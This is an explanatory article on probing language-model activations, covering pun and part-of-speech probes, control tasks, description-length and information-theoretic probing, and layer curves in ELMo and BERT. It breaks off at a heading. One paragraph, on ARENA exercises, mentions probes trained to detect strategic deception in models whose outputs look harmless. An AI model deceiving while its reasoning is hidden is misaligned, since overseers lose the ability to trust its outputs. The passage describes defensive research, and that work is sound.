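# First questions in interpretability: where information appears across a model's layers, and what simple probes can detect

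## The questions a beginner asks of a model, and the tools for them

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained neural network between its input and its output. In a language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, the input is text and the output is a prediction of how the text continues. To make that prediction, the model computes a very large number of intermediate values. It learned to compute them during training and nobody labelled them, so researchers have to work out what they represent. One of the oldest methods, and usually the first that newcomers learn, is to collect these values for sentences with a known property and test whether a simple formula can recover the property from the values alone.

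Northeastern University teaches the method in Neural Mechanics, a course run by David Bau's research group. In Bau Lab's *Week 4*, from the 2026 course, students load 20 to 30 puns and as many sentences that are not puns, run each one through a language model, and save the model's internal values at the last position of the sentence. One pun is "The dieter went to the paint store to get thinner"; in the matching plain sentence, the dieter buys paint. Students then draw scatter plots at an early layer (5), a middle one (15) and a late one (25), with puns in one colour and plain sentences in another. They discuss which layer separates the colours best and whether the gap is clean or fuzzy.

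### What there is to measure

A language model processes text as tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes parts of words or punctuation marks. A lookup table turns each token into a vector, a fixed-length list of typically 768 to 12,288 numbers. At this stage, "thinner" gets the same vector whether it ends a joke or describes a rope.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention computes, for each token position, a weighted mix of information from that position and the earlier ones, and it is the only place where information crosses from one token to another. The MLP block (for multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately: it multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function such as setting negative numbers to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix. Neither part replaces the vector. Both add to it:

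x(l+1) = x(l) + attention output + MLP output

Here x(l) is the vector at one position entering layer l. Researchers call this vector the residual stream because every layer adds to it. Bau Lab's *Week 1* writes attention and the MLP block as functions of the same incoming vector, which is true of some models. In most, attention adds its output first, and the MLP block takes the sum as its input. After the last layer, another matrix, the unembedding, turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. In the course's example, "Miles Davis plays the", "trumpet" gets the highest score.

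An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position. A 12-token sentence in a 32-layer model yields a grid of 384 activations (12 × 32), and every measurement applies to one cell. "The model represents humour" is shorthand for something like "the activation at layer 15, at the final period, differs between puns and other sentences".

The choice of position matters. If a student reads the activation at the last word, "thinner" and "paint" already have different vectors before the first layer, so the two sentences differ there for a reason unrelated to humour. At the period, the starting vector in most current models is the same for every sentence, so no classifier could do better than chance on that vector. Any difference between puns and plain sentences at that position must have come from the earlier words through attention. Bau (2026) recommended punctuation as a place to start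 for this kind of work in his class of 3 February, because several experiments have found that models gather information about a phrase or sentence there.

Layer numbers are also hard to compare across models, because models have different numbers of layers. Layer 25 is 78% of the way through a model with 32 layers but 31% of the way through one with 80. Depth, the fraction of the model's layers already passed, is a safer unit for comparing results.

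### From a scatter plot to a probe

The students can't directly plot a vector with thousands of entries, so they first reduce it to two. The usual tool is principal component analysis (PCA). It subtracts the average activation, finds the direction along which the points spread out most, then finds the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the first. Each sentence is plotted by its position along these two directions. PCA doesn't use the labels, so if puns and plain sentences form separate groups in the plot, the difference between them is one of the largest in the data. If they overlap, they may still differ along a direction with less spread, because sentence length or topic may account for the greatest spread.

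A probe is a small model trained on the activations of a larger one to predict a chosen property, such as whether a sentence is a pun. Bau Lab's *Tutorial* describes running the larger model on labelled sentences, saving its activations, training the probe on them while the larger model's weights stay fixed, and testing the probe on sentences held back from training. A linear probe multiplies each entry of the activation by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. A positive total counts as "pun" and a negative one as "not a pun", so the weights define a direction in the activations that separates the two.

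Two dimensions are enough to do this by hand. The activations below are invented. Six sentences serve for fitting and four for testing.

| Sentence | Activation | Difference-in-means score | Logistic-regression score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pun A | (2, 1) | +1 | +1.5 |
| Pun B | (3, 3) | +6 | +1.5 |
| Pun C | (4, 2) | +8 | +4.5 |
| Plain A | (1, 2) | −1 | −1.5 |
| Plain B | (0, 0) | −6 | −1.5 |
| Plain C | (−1, 1) | −8 | −4.5 |
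| Held-out pun D | (3, 2) | +5 | +2.5 |
| Held-out pun E | (3, 1) | +4 | +3.5 |
| Held-out plain D | (0, 2) | −4 | −3.5 |
| Held-out plain E | (2, 3) | +3 (wrong) | −0.5 |

The standard way to fit the weights is logistic regression. It converts a score s into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and adjusts weights and constant step by step until the probabilities match the labels as well as possible. Start with all weights at zero. Every sentence then has a score of 0 and a probability of one half, so the formula is wrong by one half on each. Each pun pulls the weights towards its own activation, and each plain sentence pushes them away, with a force equal to the current error:

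½ [(2, 1) + (3, 3) + (4, 2)] − ½ [(1, 2) + (0, 0) + (−1, 1)] = (4.5, 1.5)

The first step therefore goes in the direction (3, 1). Subtracting the average of the plain sentences, (0, 1), from the average of the puns, (3, 2), gives the same direction. A probe that stops here is a difference-in-means probe, whose direction is the mean activation of one class minus that of the other. With the cut-off halfway between the two means, the score is 3 × (first entry) + 1 × (second entry) − 6. This probe classifies all six training sentences and three of the four held-out ones correctly.

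Logistic regression continues to adjust the direction. Sentences that already have the right probability stop affecting it, so the borderline ones have more influence and the direction turns. Without a penalty on large weights, it ends up at (2, −1), with the score 2 × (first entry) − 1 × (second entry) − 1.5, up to scale. This classifies all ten sentences correctly. The second weight is now negative, even though puns have the higher second entry on average (2 against 1), because the two entries tend to rise and fall together within each class and subtracting one from the other cancels that shared movement.

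Bau made the same point with an invented class of students, some of whom passed an exam and some of whom failed. Logistic regression on two variables, homework marks and hours spent on homework, separated the two groups well. But following its direction would mean getting higher marks while spending less time on homework, whereas following the difference in means would mean increasing both. He therefore preferred the difference in means when the aim is to change a model's behaviour, since it at least keeps whatever causal variable is in the data. He also granted that no direction will help if everything measured is downstream of the cause, as umbrella use is of rain.

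Both of these are linear. A nonlinear probe has at least one hidden layer, which lets it combine entries in ways that a weighted sum cannot. Bau Lab gives the formula W₂ · ReLU(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where h is the activation and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The extra power makes a probe's high accuracy weaker evidence of what the model represents. Bau (2026) compared a linear probe to a maths test taken with a pencil, and a nonlinear one to the same test taken with pocket calculators, where everybody scores higher but the teacher learns less about what the class has learned. Control tasks, in which the labels are random, measure this problem for part-of-speech tags.

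### Why the held-out sentences matter

A straight line often can't separate six labelled points in two dimensions, but a flat boundary can in a real model, where activations have hundreds or thousands of entries. Barring coincidences, 59 entries are enough to split 60 points perfectly under any labelling, even a random one. A linear probe's 100% accuracy on the 60 sentences of the pun exercise is therefore not evidence of anything, and only its accuracy on new sentences counts. With 20 held-out sentences and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is about 9 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a strong signal but far too large to distinguish layer 15 from layer 17.

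Repeating the procedure with a new probe at each layer and plotting the scores against depth gives a layer curve. As an alternative to accuracy, Bau suggested scoring with Cohen's d, the distance between the two class means along the probe's direction divided by the standard deviation of the data. He used the difference in means on activations at the period for a set of 205 puns. The separation was largest around layer 27, and a PCA plot showed the funny and serious sentences partly separated. To guard against overfitting, he told the class to find the direction with half of the data and measure the separation on the other half.

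A student objected that the funny versions end in different words from the serious ones, so the activations at the period may only reflect the last word. Bau thought this unlikely, because the joke words look ordinary out of context, but he agreed that it could be a confounder and that the plot did not yet establish awareness of humour. Splitting the data in half does not rule this out if the same kinds of words appear in both halves. A better test would use puns and plain sentences that end in the same words. Someone else suggested running a model too weak to understand the jokes, to see whether its activations also separate. Bau said he had not done this but that students should.

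### What courses teach, and why they start here

Exercises for beginners repeatedly address three questions: at which layer a property becomes readable, how the vector at one token changes through the network, and what it means when one kind of probe succeeds and another fails. The layer curve, which Bau Lab calls the "layer progression test", addresses the first. Students spend the course's opening week on the second, using the logit lens to decode each layer's activation into words and watch a prediction form. For the third, Bau Lab recommends starting with a linear probe, trying a nonlinear one if the linear probe fails and there is reason to think the information is there, and treating the gap between their results as a finding in its own right.

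In early 2026, ARENA, a training programme for people who want to work on AI safety, added exercises on linear probes that use true and false statements instead of puns. A companion page, *ARENA chapter 1.3.1 · Linear Probes*, puts the evidence in order of strength. Learners plot the activations at the final period, trace a layer curve, check whether the direction still works on a different set of statements, and finally edit the activation to see whether the model's answer changes. Later exercises apply the same method to deception. They follow *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, in which Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive, and on responses to simple role-play scenarios. So researchers use the same tool as beginners when a model's output looks harmless but its internal reasoning may not be.

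The main reason to begin with probes is that they require little computation. Tracing a behaviour by intervening on a model's parts one at a time takes many runs. A probe takes one run per sentence, and can then be fitted in seconds on a laptop without the model. People teaching themselves the field are often advised to code a linear probe by hand within the first month, on a model as small as GPT-2 Small, which dates from 2019 and has 12 layers. Sometimes the learner does not need to run a model at all. *Tutorial: Geometry of Truth Probes*, part of the documentation for one developer's software, supplies precomputed activations for 7,600 true and false statements from all 24 layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters. Each activation has 896 entries, and the reader can train probes on them without a graphics processor.

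The pun project ran into a limit of small models, however. Before anyone looked at activations, Neural Mechanics' *Do LLMs Know What a Pun Is?* compared how five models from Llama, Meta's openly available family, complete unfinished jokes. The test used 50 jokes that models normally finish with a plain word. Each appeared once after two puns and once after two serious sentences. The models fell into two groups, according to the results recorded in the project's *Experiments*.

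| Model | Pun completions after serious sentences | Pun completions after puns |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 0% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 14% | 52% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 14% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 22% | 64% |

With 50 jokes, a rise of two percentage points means one more sentence, so the two smaller models hardly responded to the jokes around them. The project calls the jump between 8 and 70 billion parameters a phase transition, which is a strong term given that it tested no model between those sizes. Even so, a pun probe may fail on an 8-billion-parameter model only because the model does not understand puns. Grammar is a safer subject for a first project, since much smaller models handle it well.

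### Present, readable, used

Saying that a model "knows" something at a certain layer combines three claims that need separate evidence, so a good layer curve alone is not enough to justify it.

The weakest claim is that the information is present, meaning that some function of the activation, however complicated, gives the property. Bau illustrated how little this can mean with a tiny network that Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams trained in the 1980s to detect mirror-symmetric patterns. One of its units receives an input of 3.6 when only the first pixel is on, −7.1 when only the second is on, −3.5 when both are on, and 0 when neither is. This value fully determines whether the first pixel is on, but the "on" and "off" cases alternate as the value increases, so no single cut-off separates them. A linear probe therefore could not learn the pattern, though a nonlinear one could.

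A stronger claim is that the information is linearly readable, meaning that a linear probe predicts the property on examples it was not trained on. Bau remarked that modern papers rarely define the term precisely, and that in practice people accept 80% or 90% accuracy. Linear readability matters because a linear probe takes a weighted sum of its inputs, as each neuron does in its first step, so the next layer could in principle extract whatever the probe can. Bau presented the converse, that all useful information is linearly readable when the network uses it, as a hypothesis. The symmetry network is an exception, though he added that large networks seem to produce few of them.

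Neither claim implies that the model uses the information. Bau Lab gives the hypothetical example of a probe that recovers the number of vowels in a sentence with 95% accuracy. The count may well be a by-product of how the model stores spelling, with no effect on its output. To find out, a researcher has to intervene by changing the activation during a run and observing the output. The output sometimes stays the same even though the probe was nearly perfect. It can also change even though a linear probe found nothing, because the model stores the property in a form that no weighted sum can detect or spreads it over several layers.

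## Part-of-speech tags and the probe that learns the task itself

A part-of-speech tag gives the grammatical role of a word in its sentence, such as noun, verb or adjective. The role depends on context, so "love" is a noun in "love is blind" and a verb in "they love puns". By 2019, probes could recover these tags from language models' activations with about 97% accuracy. This doesn't by itself show that the models had learned grammar from plain text, because the probe also learns, from hundreds of thousands of tagged words. It could use the activation only to identify the word and then supply that word's usual tag. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measured how accurate a probe can be when it works this way.

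### A task that only memorising can solve

For each distinct word in the vocabulary, or word type, Hewitt and Liang drew one tag at random and gave it to every occurrence of the word. For example, they might tag every "love" as a preposition and every "the" as a plural noun. This control task has the same inputs and the same 45 possible tags as real part-of-speech tagging. The mix of tags is also roughly the same, because they drew tags in the proportions found in real text.

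Grammar doesn't help predict these labels, because each word's tag is unrelated to the tags of other words. The activations can't contain the labels either, since the model finished training before the labels were randomly drawn. To answer correctly, a probe has to identify the word from the activation and have memorized that word's random tag. It can only guess the tags of words that weren't in its training sentences. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

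Because each word type keeps the same random tag, memorising the tags helps a probe on new sentences, which reuse most of the same words. Shuffling the labels example by example is a different test. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) did this for probes that sort the evidence available to a model into three classes. Average accuracy over 13 models fell to 33%, which is chance, from between 69% and 91% with the real labels. This rules out some errors in the procedure, such as test answers leaking into training. But even a probe with a perfect memory would score at chance, because the shuffled labels of new examples are unrelated to anything it memorised.

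### Equal accuracy, unequal selectivity

Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a 2018 language model with an older design than the transformers behind current chatbots. ELMo first computes a vector for each word from its spelling alone (layer 0), then passes the vectors through two recurrent layers that process the sentence word by word in both directions. They used tagged text from the Penn Treebank, with 39,832 training sentences and about 950,000 words. The scores below are for the first recurrent layer, on sentences held back from training.

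| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 |
| Linear, limited to 10 directions | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Out of 1,000 words, the linear probe gets 972 real tags and 712 random tags right, so its selectivity is 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0 percentage points. The nonlinear probe, which has one hidden layer, has a selectivity of 97.3 − 92.8 = 4.5 points. The two differ by only one word in a thousand on the real task, but the nonlinear probe is much better at memorising random tags, partly because it has more weights. ELMo's activations have 1,024 entries, so a linear probe for 45 tags needs about 46,000 weights, while the nonlinear one has more than a million.

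Low selectivity makes the 97.3% weak evidence that the activations contain grammatical information, because the probe could have scored well without it. Selectivity doesn't measure how much of the score comes from memory and how much from the model, since a probe that can memorise may still use a simpler rule when the real tags follow one. The linear probe's score is also open to doubt, because that probe reaches 71% on random tags.

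Most of the nonlinear probe's capacity was unnecessary. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points and nearly quadrupled selectivity. Training on fewer sentences also improved selectivity for tags, which suggests that a probe needs fewer examples to learn the real task than the random one. Dropout, which randomly switches off entries during training, was the usual remedy at the time, but a rate of 40% slightly lowered the one-layer probe's selectivity, to 4.1.

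Hewitt and Liang also compared the errors of the two kinds of probe. The nonlinear probe often labelled singular names ending in -s, such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural. Hewitt and Liang suspected it was combining a misleading sign of plurality with a sign that the word was a name. But the nonlinear probe was better at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases such as "rental equipment".

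The case for simple probes was weaker on a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically. A nonlinear probe scored 92.3%, against 89.0% for the closest equivalent of a linear probe. The nonlinear probe's selectivity was −0.7, meaning it did slightly better on the random version of the task than on the real one. Hewitt and Liang accepted that a researcher might still choose the nonlinear probe, since the simpler one seemed unable to extract some of the information.

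### More dimensions than examples

A probe trained on 950,000 words has to memorise by word type. Even a linear probe can memorise each example separately when the training set is as small as the 60 sentences of the pun exercise, because each sentence gives one equation to satisfy and the probe usually has more than 60 weights to adjust.

A linear probe on activations with d entries has d weights and one constant, so there are d + 1 numbers to choose. Suppose the probe should give a score of exactly +1 to every example in one class and −1 to every example in the other. Each example x then supplies one equation:

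w · x + b = +1 or −1

Here w stands for the weights and b for the constant. With d + 1 examples, there are d + 1 equations in d + 1 unknowns. They have a solution if the points are in general position, meaning no three lie on one line, no four on one plane, and so on. The labels appear only on the right-hand side, so a solution exists for every labelling.

In two dimensions, a straight line can split any three points into two classes, however they are labelled, as long as the points are not in a row. It can't always split four points. For example, no line works if the corners of a square alternate between the classes. A linear probe on activation vectors with 4,096 entries, a common size for models with around 8 billion parameters, can fit any labelling of 4,097 points in general position, so it can fit a few hundred sentences however they are labelled.

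Testing on held-out examples guards against memorisation only if those examples don't repeat what the probe could have memorised. Hewitt and Liang's nonlinear probe scored 92.8% on meaningless labels because the training and test sentences shared words. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) tested properties of word pairs and triples without letting any pair or triple appear in both sets. Memorising them therefore doesn't help a probe on the test, but it can still apply a general pattern because the individual words appeared in training. The number of examples matters even more for a nonlinear probe, since larger probes need more data to train and may learn the task themselves, according to *On the data requirements of probing* (2022).

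### Untrained models and surface features

Control tasks change the labels, while a second safeguard is to keep the real labels and replace some or all of the model's trained weights with random ones. If the probe does nearly as well on the randomized model, training the model contributed little to the original score.

Hewitt and Liang put an untrained recurrent network on top of ELMo's trained word vectors (layer 0). A linear probe on this network tagged 96.3% of words correctly, almost as many as the 96.6% on ELMo's second trained layer. An untrained network scrambles its input without destroying it, so the probe can still identify the word and often detect something about the neighbouring words. The two differed more in selectivity, which was 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for the trained layer.

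A probe's accuracy depends heavily on how much of the model is random. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) reset every weight of GPT-2 Small to random values, including its word vectors. A nonlinear probe's accuracy on part-of-speech tags dropped from 94.0% to 47.9%. Always guessing the most frequent tag would have scored 12.6%, so a probe can extract a good deal even from entirely random vectors.

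The third safeguard is to train a classifier on surface features of the text, such as its words, length and punctuation, without using the model. This is the natural check for the pun exercise, where a student worried that the activations at the period reflected only the last word. If a classifier given only the last word separates puns from plain sentences equally well, the probe's accuracy is not evidence that the activations encode humour. A control task in its original form would not help here, because each sentence occurs only once and has no fixed label to memorise. In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, Belinkov (2021) noted that control tasks suit properties of words and that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences.

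Surface baselines also work outside text. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) probed video question-answering models to test whether their activations show that they have seen enough to answer. A probe that received only brightness, contrast and motion scored between 0.58 and 0.66, where 0.5 is chance. The weakest model result beat its own baseline by 0.16. The paper also warns that controls that score at chance by construction "cannot fail", so they are not evidence on their own.

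### Counting the bits

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed replacing accuracy with a measure that also includes the effort needed to achieve it. In their example, Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the tags, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives the correct tag probability p, sending that tag takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and about 0.014 bits when p is 0.99. But Bob doesn't start with a trained probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to get one to him.

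The simpler of Voita and Titov's two methods, the online code, includes this cost by training the probe as the transmission goes along. Alice sends a small first block of tags without any prediction. Both then train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue to the end. The total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(next block of tags | its activations)

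where K is the number of possible tags, t₁ is the size of the first block, pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks, and the sum runs over all later blocks. In the ELMo experiment, the first block was 0.1% of the data. That is about 950 tags at log₂ 45 ≈ 5.5 bits each, or roughly 5 kilobits. At the same rate, the whole set would take more than 5,000 kilobits. If the tags have a simple relation to the activations, the probe predicts well after a few blocks and the rest is cheap to send.

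The other method, the variational code, charges for the probe's weights directly:

L = KL(β ‖ α) − E[Σ log₂ p(tag | activation)]

Here α is a distribution over the weights that Alice and Bob agree on in advance, β is the distribution learned in training, and KL measures, in bits, how far β is from α. The second term is the average number of bits needed to send the tags with weights drawn from β. A probe that needs many precisely set weights takes many bits to send. The two methods gave similar results, so the table shows only results from the online code, for a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units.

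| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones. The vectors there carry no context, so the probe can't tell from them whether "love" is a noun or a verb, while in the control task every word has just one tag. The random tags still took 75% more bits to encode. Voita and Titov repeated the comparison with ten different probe designs. At this layer, eight of them were more accurate on the random tags, but none had a shorter code length for them.

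The variational method also removes units that the probe doesn't need. At layer 1, it left 55 and 35 units in the probe's two hidden layers for real tags, and 272 and 260 for random ones. Hewitt and Liang had to search by hand for a suitable probe size, but the variational method finds one during training.

Accuracy and selectivity rank ELMo's layers differently. With a linear probe, the first recurrent layer's accuracy is 0.6 points higher than the second's, but its selectivity is 5.4 points lower. Hewitt and Liang left open which layer represents parts of speech better. The real tags have a shorter description length at the first layer, which suggests that they are easier to extract there. The second layer is more selective only because its probe scores lower on the random tags (65.2% against 71.2%), so its advantage may mean only that word identity is harder to read from that layer.

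### What the sentence already contains

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected to the question itself. They defined the aim of probing as estimating mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing an activation R reduces uncertainty about a tag T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag T before the activation R is known, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A model computes its activations from the sentence S by a fixed procedure, and processing data can't add information, so I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S). If no two sentences produce the same activations, one could in principle recover the sentence from them, so I(T; R) = I(T; S).

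The activations therefore contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. This is true even of an untrained network, as long as it gives different sentences different activations, so the question of whether the information is present has the same answer for every such model. On this view, the choice between "the model encodes it" and "the probe learned it" is a false dichotomy. A researcher who wants to estimate the information should use the most accurate probe available, however complex, because every probe gives a lower bound and the most accurate one gives the tightest.

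Pimentel and colleagues also estimated how much context adds by comparing BERT, a transformer whose activations depend on the whole sentence, with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. In English, the uncertainty about a tag was 3.61 bits. BERT's activations reduced it to 0.23 bits and fastText's vectors to 0.39, so context added only 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the original uncertainty. The estimated gain from context was positive in five of the eleven languages and zero or negative in the other six. The true gain can't be negative if BERT's activations also determine which word they belong to.

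Those negative values are the best reason not to give up on probing. They arise because a real probe, trained on limited data, can't extract all the information in a representation. Representations differ in how easily a probe can extract their information, and Pimentel and colleagues concluded that the field should define this ease of extraction properly, though they did not attempt it. One candidate measure is description length, which counts the examples or weights a probe needs, and a cruder one is a linear probe's held-out accuracy.

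Pimentel and colleagues objected that control tasks penalise memorisation, although knowing a language involves memorising a great many words. A lookup table could solve the control task without learning any weights. This is a good argument against choosing the probe with the highest selectivity, but a weaker one against reporting the control score next to the real one. Pimentel and colleagues agreed that probes need baselines. Their alternative compares the activations with a simplified version, such as a vector for the word alone. Zhu and Rudzicz's *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) later found this criterion and selectivity almost equivalent, both in theory and in experiments, according to Belinkov.

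Li and colleagues raised a more practical problem. They learned a sequence of vectors to place before the input, which steers GPT-2 itself to output the tag, rather than training a separate classifier on its activations. On the fully random GPT-2, this method scored 13.1%, barely above always giving the most frequent tag, so it seems to learn very little on its own. On the trained model, it reached 94.3%, yet its selectivity was the lowest of the three methods they compared.

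| Method | Trained GPT-2: real tags | Trained GPT-2: random tags | Selectivity | Random GPT-2: random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned prompt | 94.3% | 74.5% | 19.8 | 7.7% |
| Nonlinear probe | 94.0% | 69.6% | 24.4 | 45.7% |
| Linear probe | 89.6% | 48.8% | 40.8 | 35.8% |

The last column shows that control accuracy depends on which model's activations the probe receives, so it doesn't measure only the probe's ability to memorise. Words are easier to identify from a trained model's activations, which raises accuracy on the random tags as well. Selectivity therefore allows a fair comparison of two probes on the same activations, but not of two layers or two models, unless word identity is equally easy to read in both.

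### Controls in current work

Researchers still use the original random-tag control. Starace, Papakostas and colleagues (2023), in *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories*, got 96% on real tags and 63% on random ones with a nonlinear probe on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. This selectivity of 33 shows that a probe with hidden layers can still be selective. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) calculates selectivity at each layer and subtracts the linear probe's selectivity from that of the larger, nonlinear probe. It interprets a negative result as a sign that the larger probe picks up spurious correlations. For Hewitt and Liang's probes, the result would be 4.5 − 26.0 = −21.5, even though both were equally accurate on real tags, so a negative result may show only that the larger probe could memorise more.

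For other properties, researchers have to work out what a probe could memorise. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether an activation from a model's written-out reasoning would correct the answer when inserted into another run. Activations from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore gives each position its own random label. Another shuffles the real labels within each position, and all 50 probes at the main layers scored higher than this control.

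*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026), a preprint, applied these safeguards to benchmark contamination, where a model's training data may have included the test questions. The method trains a probe to distinguish the suspect questions from comparable ones that were not in the training data. Such a probe will use any difference between the two sets, including topic and style. Braun therefore trained a surface baseline on word vectors, short strings of characters, text length and another model's predictions, and planned to count only the probe's accuracy above that baseline. He added a run with random labels to detect leaks, and a run on random directions in the activations to check that the result didn't come from having too many dimensions for the number of questions.

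Subtracting the baseline was unreliable, for a reason related to the dimension problem. In simulations without contamination, a test designed to have a 5% false-alarm rate had a rate of 3% when the baseline had 96 features and 99% when it had 1,200. With more features and the same number of questions, the baseline classifier's held-out accuracy fell from 65% to 57%. It therefore underestimated the surface difference, and the shortfall looked like contamination. Braun switched to testing the shape of the layer curve, because a baseline that is the same at every layer cancels out when layers are compared.

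Even the corrected method detected no contamination in Pythia, a family of openly available language models. One result had looked significant, with a p-value of 0.0075, but the p-value rose to 0.0745 once Braun allowed for uncertainty in a second baseline, which estimates how surface differences alone would shape the curve. The method also missed the contamination in models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated, so it has yet to detect a known case.

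## Grammar and meaning across the layers

When researchers say that a property "emerges" at a certain layer, they may mean that a probe scores highest there, that its score rises most there, or that a probe with access to every layer relies most on that one. These can be three different layers in the same model. Much of the disagreement about where language models represent grammar and meaning comes from comparing results that use different definitions.

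### The first layer curves

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, drew layer curves for networks that classify images. They compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network, because a probe measures the network without changing it. One of their networks was ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. It has 16 blocks, and each adds its output to a running activation, much as the layers of a language model do. The probes had to predict the same 1,000 categories. Alain and Bengio kept the probes small by pooling each channel of the activation into one number for the whole image.

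| Position in ResNet-50 | Numbers given to the probe | Error on held-out images |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 3 | 99% |
| Block 1 | 256 | 94% |
| Block 7 | 512 | 76% |
| Block 8 | 1,024 | 77% |
| Block 13 | 1,024 | 51% |
| Block 14 | 2,048 | 41% |
| Block 16 | 2,048 | 31% |

The error falls at every block except the eighth. Some of the fall may be due to the growing number of inputs to the probe, but the error also drops from 77% to 51% between blocks 8 and 13, where the number of inputs stays the same.

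Processing can't add information, so the improvement must mean that the categories become easier for a simple formula to extract. Alain and Bengio illustrated this with a picture of a lion and a printout of raw computer codes. The printout contains more information, but only the picture would let someone recognize the danger in time.

Probe accuracy can rise across the layers even in an untrained network. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, the probes' error fell from 8% to 2% over the layers while all the weights were still random. The accuracy curve is more useful for finding faults. Alain and Bengio built a 128-layer network with a shortcut around the first half. The network learned its task, but the probes showed that no useful signal passed through the bypassed half.

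Image classifiers are a special case because their training pushes the last layer to make these categories linearly readable. A language model is trained to predict a word, which doesn't require its last layer to make the current word's part of speech easy to read. So there is no reason to expect probe accuracy for grammar to keep rising through the last layer.

### Eight tasks in BERT

Older language software often worked as a pipeline. One program tagged the parts of speech, the next worked out the sentence structure, and later ones identified names, determined who did what to whom, and matched pronouns to the people they referred to. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, tested whether BERT's layers follow the same order. BERT, whose larger version has 24 layers, learned mainly by filling in missing words using the text on both sides of the gap.

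Their method, edge probing, puts different kinds of linguistic analysis into one format. The probe receives BERT's activations for one or two spans of a sentence and predicts a label. It receives nothing from outside the spans, so any information about the rest of the sentence has to come from those activations. The examples below are invented.

| Task | Input to the probe | Label |
|---|---|---|
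| Part of speech | "burned" | verb |
| Constituents | "the soup" | noun phrase |
| Dependencies | "chef" and "burned" | subject |
| Entities | "Toronto" | place |
| Semantic roles | "burned" and "the soup" | thing affected |
| Coreference | "the chef" and "she" | same person |
| Semantic proto-roles | "burned" and "the chef" | was aware of the event |
| Relations | "the fire" and "the smoke" | cause and effect |

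Tenney and colleagues used two measures instead of simply training one probe per layer, because information about a span may be spread over several layers, and a later layer may no longer contain what an earlier one did.

For the first, the probe receives a weighted mix of all layers:

h = γ · Σ s(ℓ) · h(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the activation at layer ℓ, where layer 0 holds the starting vectors, and γ is an overall scale. The weights s(ℓ) are positive, sum to 1, and are learned together with the probe. Their centre of gravity, Σ ℓ · s(ℓ), is the average layer number weighted by s(ℓ).

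For the second measure, they trained a series of probes. The first receives only layer 0, the next a mix of layers 0 and 1, and so on up to the full model. The gain Δ(ℓ) is the improvement in score when layer ℓ joins the mix. The expected layer is the average layer number weighted by these gains:

expected layer = Σ ℓ · Δ(ℓ) / Σ Δ(ℓ)

Both sums start at layer 1, so they leave out examples that the probe already gets right from the starting vectors. For part of speech, those examples were 89% of the words.

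By both measures, parts of speech came first, followed by constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. Grammatical tasks tended to depend on a few layers, while for relations and proto-roles the mixing weights were close to uniform and the score kept improving through nearly all layers. Layer 1 was enough for many entities, but the rest needed many more layers. In the 12-layer version of BERT, the tasks appeared in about the same order and at about the same relative depth.

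However, the two measures place the same tasks at very different layers. For many tasks, the gains were largest in layers 1 to 7, but the mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attributed the early gains to easy cases that a probe can predict from shallow cues, and thought the harder cases needed the later layers.

The order also holds only on average. In a sentence beginning "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", probes on early layers labelled "toronto" as a place. Once the probes identified it as the thing being smoked, meaning beaten, the label changed to an organisation, the sports team, so a decision about meaning came before the final decision about the type of name. Tenney and colleagues called the study exploratory and left open whether other models show the same trends.

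### Three readings of the same scores

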